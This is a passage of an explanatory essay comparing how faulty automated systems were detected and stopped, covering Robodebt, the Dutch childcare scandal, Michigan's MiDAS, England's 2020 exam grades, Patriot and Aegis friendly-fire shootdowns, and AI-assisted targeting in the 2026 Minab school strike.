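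In the pilot that followed, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisors that the process did not gather the information needed to work out a debt properly. According to the inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), she wrote to the head of the department a year later, but the head failed to engage with her concerns.

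By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints. The department had never obtained legal advice on averaging, and its acting head asked for some. The Commission found that when the permanent head returned, she told staff to stop working on the request because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had just opened an inquiry that threatened the scheme. Officials at Social Services withheld the 2014 advice from him and obtained a new opinion from one of the same lawyers, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's staff learned of the earlier concerns from another document, the officials told them that the process had since changed to address them, which the Commission found plainly false. The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to the department's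 assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments cited his report for the next two years to defend the scheme. His review therefore did more harm than no review would have done, because it gave ministers an independent authority to quote.

### A tribunal that the department could ignore

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders officials' decisions. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme.

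When the department lost a case, it lost only that debt, whereas an appeal could have led to a ruling on the whole scheme. First-instance rulings were hard for outsiders to find, and the Commission later recommended publishing the important ones. According to The Canberra Times, the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that made it doubtful. The department could therefore point to rulings on both sides, although only the rulings against averaging had examined the legal question.

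The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the March 2017 ruling. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions a year for each member of staff. Her branch had already compiled summaries of the cases about averaging, so nobody needed to read every decision.

Two outside firms also found problems in the scheme. The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report in mid-2017 when the head of the department decided it should not be delivered. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Social Services paid the invoice but did not have the advice finalised or show it to the minister.

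### When silence counts as a debt

Robodebt reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring recipients to show that they did not owe the money claimed, with evidence of earnings from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. This was unfair to people who had lost old payslips. It also made complaints less useful as a warning to the department, because almost anything a recipient did looked like a sign that the scheme was working.

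If a recipient ignored the letter, the department calculated a debt from her averaged income. If she paid, she appeared to accept the debt. If she disproved it with payslips, the department recorded a completed review rather than an error. About 20% of the initial letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to no debt, as did about 48% under the next version of the scheme. The department denied that the letters had any error rate, but a method that raises a false suspicion against nearly half the people it selects is a poor one.

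Only an appeal clearly counted as a dispute, and few people appealed. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal and made several of the 2017 rulings, estimates that it corrected 0.05% of robodebts (Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*). This is close to the Commission's figure of 431 cases out of 794,000 debts. A manager who measured error by successful appeals would have concluded that the scheme made almost no mistakes.

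The burden of proof also determined who would discover the fault. If the department had needed fortnightly payslips before it could demand money, its own staff would have seen in thousands of files that the average was wrong. Instead it left recipients to find the payslips, and each of them saw only one case. Officials also treated the averaged debt as proof of misconduct. In a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the Commission criticises internal legal advice for assuming that anyone with such a debt must have failed to report a change in income, which was the ground for charging a penalty. A 10% penalty would have added A$520 to the woman's imaginary debt.

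### Two lawsuits end the averaging

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a ruling against averaging would have undermined every similar debt. The department recalculated her debt within days. In March, government solicitors wrote in draft advice that she had good prospects of winning and that the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, should consider the scheme as a whole. Officials took five months to send him the papers. Meanwhile, Deanna Amato brought a second case. The Commission found that in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

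On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, delivered his opinion that raising debts solely by averaging was unlawful. The minister responsible learned of the opinion on 29 October. On 19 November, eight weeks after it was delivered, he announced that the department would stop the practice. The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020.

Carney concludes that the courts brought Robodebt under control after cheaper forms of review had failed. The courts had an advantage over the Ombudsman and the tribunal because the department could not ignore a judge's ruling or easily persuade the claimants' lawyers that the scheme was sound.

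### Dutch parents and the missing receipt

Dutch parents received their childcare allowance in advance and had to show afterwards that they had paid their own share of the costs. If they could not document all of it, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might owe the full €10,000. Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

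From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that these staff received no explanation of the scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority had concluded that the tax authority unlawfully used applicants' nationality to assess risk. The model flagged particular families, but officials and judges themselves applied the all-or-nothing rule, under which a missing receipt could lead to a ruinous debt.

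In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents who used the same childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. The memo is the best-known internal warning, though it may not have been the first. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same parents in August 2017.

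In Australia the tribunal rejected the faulty method, but the department kept using it. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for parents' appeals, had endorsed the all-or-nothing rule. The court abandoned that interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

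### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Claimants' lawyers showed that it could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly across its weeks, so that someone who had worked for a month and then lost her job seemed to be earning while receiving benefits. Robodebt made the same averaging error over a longer period.

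MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked among other things whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply, often through an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not reply, the software recorded fraud. The state could reclaim the benefits with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from her wages or tax refund. MiDAS therefore used silence as evidence of intent, which is much harder to infer from an unanswered message than the debts that Robodebt inferred the same way.

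Many people learned they had been accused of fraud only when the state seized their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and that August the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself. The state's Auditor General published critical audits in 2016, after the practice had ended.

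The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those 22 months. Of about 40,000 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong.

### Exam grades withdrawn after four days

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, expected the estimates to be generous, so it used an algorithm that fitted each school's ranking to the grades its pupils had earned in earlier years. A very able pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a grade she would probably have earned. In small classes the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, which favoured private schools.

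Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After four days of protests, Ofqual and the education secretary replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' estimates wherever the estimates were higher.

Here too, the authorities in England went ahead despite early warnings. The House of Commons Education Committee had warned in July that the system could disadvantage some groups of pupils, and Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme two days before the English results came out. The authorities overrode the system quickly, but only after the harm had become public, so the case is a poor example of early detection.

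### Comparing the delays

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS | England's exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Annual pay spread evenly over fortnights | Whole allowance reclaimed for a missing proof; discriminatory risk scores | Discrepancies and silence treated as fraud | Schools' past results used to lower pupils' grades |
| Affected | About 526,000 people | More than 40,000 recognised parents | About 34,000 false findings by software alone | About 39% of A-level grades |
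| Money | A$1.751 billion | Often tens of thousands of euros per family | Benefits plus penalties of up to four times their value | None |
| In use from | July 2015 | 2013 (risk model); the strict rule was older | October 2013 | 13 August 2020 |
| Early warning | November 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, agency lawyer | April 2015, lawsuit | July 2020, parliamentary committee |
| Stopped | November 2019 | October 2019 (strict rule) | August 2015 | 17 August 2020 |
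| Stopped by | Minister, after lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's opinion | Council of State | Agency, after a lawsuit | Regulator and minister |
| From first use to stop | 4 years 4 months | At least 6 years | 22 months | 4 days |
| From warning to stop | 5 years | 2 years 7 months | 4 months | About 5 weeks |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the warnings were of different kinds. The Australian count starts with confidential legal advice, while the Michigan count starts with a public lawsuit and so leaves out whatever the agency's staff knew before then. Still, most of the delay in the Australian and Dutch cases came after someone inside government had understood the problem. Better tools for finding errors would have done little to help with Robodebt, because its own department had measured the error before the launch.

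The pupils in England all received their results on the same morning. Schools could compare the results with their own estimates within an hour, and journalists had national figures by lunchtime, so anyone could see the pattern. Robodebt letters went out over four years to people who did not know each other, and each recipient had to work out alone whether they or the government had made the mistake.

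Pupils also had parents, teachers and members of parliament to speak for them, and nobody thought they had done anything shameful. In Australia, welfare recipients took a risk when they complained. The Commission found that the human services minister had used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. If complaining can put a person's private affairs in the newspapers, the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors.

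Ofqual already had a second set of grades on file, so it could drop the algorithm and still give pupils grades. Australia could have gone back to having staff calculate debts from payslips, but that method was slower and would have found fewer debts, and the government had already counted the savings from Robodebt in its budget. A government may reject a workable fallback if using it means giving up savings that ministers have promised.

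The English case had all of these differences, so four cases are not enough to tell which mattered most. It also had a deadline, because universities were about to fill their places. MiDAS had none of these advantages and still stopped within two years, which suggests that a lawsuit by a well-funded union can partly make up for their absence.

An agency that switches off a faulty system is left with whatever errors its fallback has, as happened after the fast override. Under the algorithm, about 28% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before and 38% with the teachers' estimates. The estimates removed the unfairness to able pupils at weaker schools, but they were considerably more generous than the grades of earlier years, and some universities had to find room for many more students than planned.

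### What these cases leave out

Official inquiries, like the AI Incident Database, cover only failures that have become public, so these cases cannot show how often automated systems fail or how long a typical fault lasts. They are better evidence of how warnings fail, because the inquiries could trace where particular documents stopped being passed on.

An inquiry's conclusions depend on what its investigators can see and how much proof they need. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021 was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy (The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021)). Two years later, with access to the internal correspondence, the Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion. The National Anti-Corruption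 Commission then examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

Most of these systems also followed simple rules. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that Australia's income averaging was wrong, yet the scheme lasted more than four years, so understanding a system is not enough to get it stopped. Machine learning could still make faults harder to challenge. The Dutch risk model learned from data, and the officials who received its scores had no formula to check. The Australian lawyers might have struggled to say what was unlawful about such a model.

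Ministers and legislators had chosen several of the policies that caused harm. The Australian government wanted savings from welfare, and Michigan's penalties came from state law. In such cases, software carries out its owners' policy on a scale they could not otherwise reach. An engineer could have fixed the averaging formula quickly, but Robodebt would not have produced the promised savings without averaging, and the Commission found that the head of the department knew this.

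### Would clerks have done better?

Defenders of automation can argue that manual administration also hides errors, and the cases give them some support. In its first year, from July 2015, Robodebt was largely manual, and staff used averaging on a much larger scale than before. In early 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts, because the instructions given to the staff who carried out that step contained the error. A legal duty of human review would have made little difference if the reviewers had followed the same instructions.

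Carney, a strong critic of Robodebt, also says that the agency's earlier computer systems protected people from some of the worst errors as it lost experienced staff. Reviewers had too little time to find less obvious mistakes and often checked only basic matters, such as whether a claimant had a partner. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong, about half the error rate of the software alone. But the state agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the comparison cannot show how much their involvement helped.

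The reply is less convincing about scale. Officials had used averaging before 2015, and some of those debts were probably also wrong, but staff had to open each file and usually spoke to the recipient, which limited how many such debts they could raise. Robodebt removed that limit. The department had assumed that almost everyone would respond online, and when that proved wrong it had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. The scheme never produced the promised savings and has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). On this evidence, Robodebt made the Australian state worse at both collecting real debts and noticing false ones.

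### Compensation and consequences

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted the benefits agency to have a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but this committed it only to considering an audit body.

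Nobody has been prosecuted as a result of the anti-corruption findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Michigan refunded about US$21 million to people it had wrongly accused. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that they could also sue the state for damages, and the state settled for US$20 million later that year. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim, and assessing the tens of thousands of applications has taken years.

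Australia cancelled or refunded the averaged debts. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest and legal costs. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission published its evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for the harm the scheme had caused. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment will be around A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

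## Air defence: two automated systems run in different ways

Officials in the benefit cases had years to stop a faulty system, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis automated much of this decision decades ago, and investigators have studied several of their worst mistakes.

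### Why armed forces automated air defence early

People can't carry out every step of intercepting a ballistic missile in time, and a mass attack would give them more targets than they could follow. Even Hawley (2017), a leading critic of how the Army used Patriot, accepts this case for automation. In *Patriot Wars*, he draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory.

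In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers at a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software tracked missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

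Suppose an officer must decide whether an object is a missile that will kill 28 people or a friendly jet with a crew of two. If she counts only lives, she should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above 2 in 30, or about 7%. That helps explain why an army might train crews to fire early. But the threshold rises to 91% if the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds for more evidence.

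### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software compares an object's speed, position, flight path and electronic emissions with those of known threats. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An object that does not answer is more likely to be hostile, but it may be a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

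In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator must authorise each shot, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, so the human is "on the loop". Hawley says operators in automatic mode can do little to influence an engagement other than halt it.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Suppose its software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 2,000 for a missile. If 10 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights pass through its airspace, half of its 20 alarms will be false. The same software would raise no such false alarms at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft.

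When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, although critics dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a comparison of Patriot and Aegis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

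### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

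The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

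Several checks that might have stopped the shot were missing:

- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked its wider picture of the airspace.

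If the power fault had disabled both kinds of IFF, the missing codes would have made no difference. A direct link to headquarters might still have saved the Tornado, because the link didn't depend on the aircraft's own equipment.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery was using. Breaking Defense reports that Patriots were in automatic mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues say that a human confirmed the wrong target in some of the 2003 incidents. If the Tornado shootdown was one of them, requiring human approval did little good, because the operator had almost no independent information to check the software against.

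### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target without firing at it.

About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

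An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. If they didn't know, they had the means to stop the missile but no clear reason to do so.

Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 Patriot engagements during the war. Ding counts three incidents in 12, including one in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery. Hawley's count gives a rate of 18%, but with so few engagements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The rate is also a share of engagements, so it doesn't show how many friendly aircraft passed safely.

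### Hawley's diagnosis and a rival to it

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A person may have the authority to stop it, but if that person can't tell when to intervene, the software makes the decision. He also complains that the US requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons was never clearly defined and could mean little more than having someone at the console.

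After the 1991 war, he says, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Their training rewarded them for performing set drills correctly, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. An Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley had warned the Army about this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. This supports his diagnosis, although the 1992 version was unpublished, and he claims only that his field can predict the kinds of errors, not their timing or number.

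Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and operators tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much with so little time and information.

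The Tornado case fits Ding's explanation better, because even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence that the target was friendly. The F/A-18 case fits Hawley's, because a director who understood the modes would probably have given a different order. But the explanations overlap, since Hawley also criticises the development process, and a clearer control system might have warned the director that "ready" meant "fire".

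Hawley is unsure that training can solve the problem. He argues that people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and that the extreme situations in which they would have to step in are hard to reproduce in a simulator. By 2017 the Army had added checks before firing and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. But it had not made training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

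### The Navy's more cautious doctrine

Aegis is the combat system on many US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Like Patriot, it can identify a target and fire without human action, but a person can halt the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two systems work similarly but that the services run them differently. The Army's guidance and training favoured the machine's decision, while the Navy's favour the human's. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

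Aegis crews can also choose which steps to automate. One setting sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third alerts the crew to a threat but leaves the firing to them. Only the Auto-Special setting lets the system fire by itself, and only at targets that meet set conditions. These finer controls come partly from the system's design, so the services' different habits can't fully explain the contrast.

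The CSET comparison also relies heavily on a Navy training manual from 1991. The manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them to have as many air units as possible look at an unidentified contact. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule could have shot down the Tornado too.

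### Iran Air 655

The Navy's approach did not prevent a far deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the crew decided to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Official investigators blamed human error under stress, including the crew's tendency to fit evidence to the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of bias against automation, in which people failed to trust a system that was right.

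Ding offers other explanations. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitudes themselves during a battle. An engineer with combat experience had pushed for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s, without success. The crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude.

In another reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If this is right, the crew may have believed accurate data about the wrong aircraft. That would be a failure of the display more than a bias against automation. The 153-page official investigation report mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times but never named RCA, which developed Aegis.

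### Another Aegis mistake in 2024

The month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had been defending a carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles. Its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and tagged two returning jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The captain decided to fire on both. The two airmen in the first jet ejected safely, and the second missile missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

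As with the Tornado, the checks that should have identified the jets had failed. The data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's IFF was not working either and that the sailors on watch didn't know it. The Navy's advice to distrust IFF was therefore of little use to them.

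After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate ceasefire could have prevented the second shot.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (December 2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy relieved the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including an IFF problem that affected ships across the fleet. These figures don't show whether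 crews now identify friendly aircraft more reliably.

### Organisation, equipment and exposure

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Patriot | Patriot | Aegis | Aegis |
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | F-14 fighter | Anti-ship missile |
| Main fault in the information | Broad criteria, no IFF reply | False radar track | Crew misreported correct altitude | IFF and data-link failures |
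| Decision to fire | Crew, though accounts of the mode differ | Software, after a misunderstood order | Captain and crew | Captain |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 290 | 0 |

These four events can't show which service's approach is safer, because the crews faced different conditions. Patriot crews were guarding troops against missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft, while the *Vincennes* was in a sea battle near a civilian air route. A fair comparison would need the number of aircraft each system tracked, how often it classified them wrongly and how often crews corrected it. People can also misidentify aircraft when no automated battery is involved. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, and Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had misidentified them.

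The changes to Patriot during the 2003 war are better evidence that organisation matters, because the equipment and the enemy stayed largely the same. Putting the launchers on standby gave people a way to hold fire, but it failed because the director did not understand how standby worked with automatic mode. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not show how much this stronger form of override would have weakened missile defence.

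## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

An armed force that plans its own attack can decide how long to spend checking each target, whereas an air-defence crew has only a minute or so to react because the enemy decides when a missile arrives. Targeting software lets the attacking force prepare many more targets in the same time, but it does not add people to check them. Armed forces have published little about how they use such software, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, journalists and groups that count the dead.

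### How software proposes a target

The US military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google initially joined but left in 2018 after protests over its role in targeting. The programme's two main parts were computer vision, which picks out people and vehicles in images and video, and decision-support software, which combines many sources on one screen and helps staff plan attacks.

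A target passes through roughly four steps, and a person can check it at each one:

1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried an investigation by Bloomberg. Staff can check where a record came from and how old it is.
2. The software proposes targets and ranks them. Staff can ask why a site is on the list and what evidence supports its label.
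3. Maven recommends weapons and helps plan the strike. Staff can compare the plan with recent images of the site and its surroundings.
4. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the target before a crew launches the weapon.

Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners click and drag to finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

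Accounts differ on how much of this was done by Claude, the language model inside Maven. Its maker, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Military Times reports that it also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If so, a military lawyer was working from a prepared draft, much as the Ming emperor did with his secretaries' draft replies.

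US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign against Iran. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

### Wrong data, wrong inference and no time

A system like this can lead people to the wrong target through three different failures:

- Wrong data: a record is false or out of date, and the software processes it exactly as designed.
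- Wrong inference: the data are accurate, but the software or a person draws the wrong conclusion, for example by taking a farm worker for a fighter.
- No time to check: evidence of the mistake exists, and a reviewer with another half-hour would have found it.

Each failure needs a different remedy. An old address has to be corrected in the database however accurate the algorithm is, and a lawyer who has two minutes per target needs more time even if the data is correct. More than one failure can affect the same strike.

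Wrong inference is the easiest of the three to measure, because testers can compare the software's answers with known objects. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but gave its answers a confidence rating of 90%. A reviewer who believed that rating would have expected 10 errors in every 100 targets, rather than about 75.

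A correct detection by software can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was judging it hostile. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

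### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Bloomberg investigated the strike and called it the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

Counts of the dead vary. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, also gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children.

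Other totals are higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March, Military Times attributes at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the monitoring group Airwars, which records victims' names and ages from public sources, counted more than 100 schoolchildren killed.

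The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, according to Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

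An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops its targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry.

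One person inside the government therefore had evidence of the error seven years before the strike. For the purposes of oversight, though, the military never detected it, because the analyst's note did not reach anyone who could take the school off the list. As far as anyone has reported, the warning never left the tool the analyst wrote it in, unlike the warnings in the Robodebt scheme, which managers received and suppressed.

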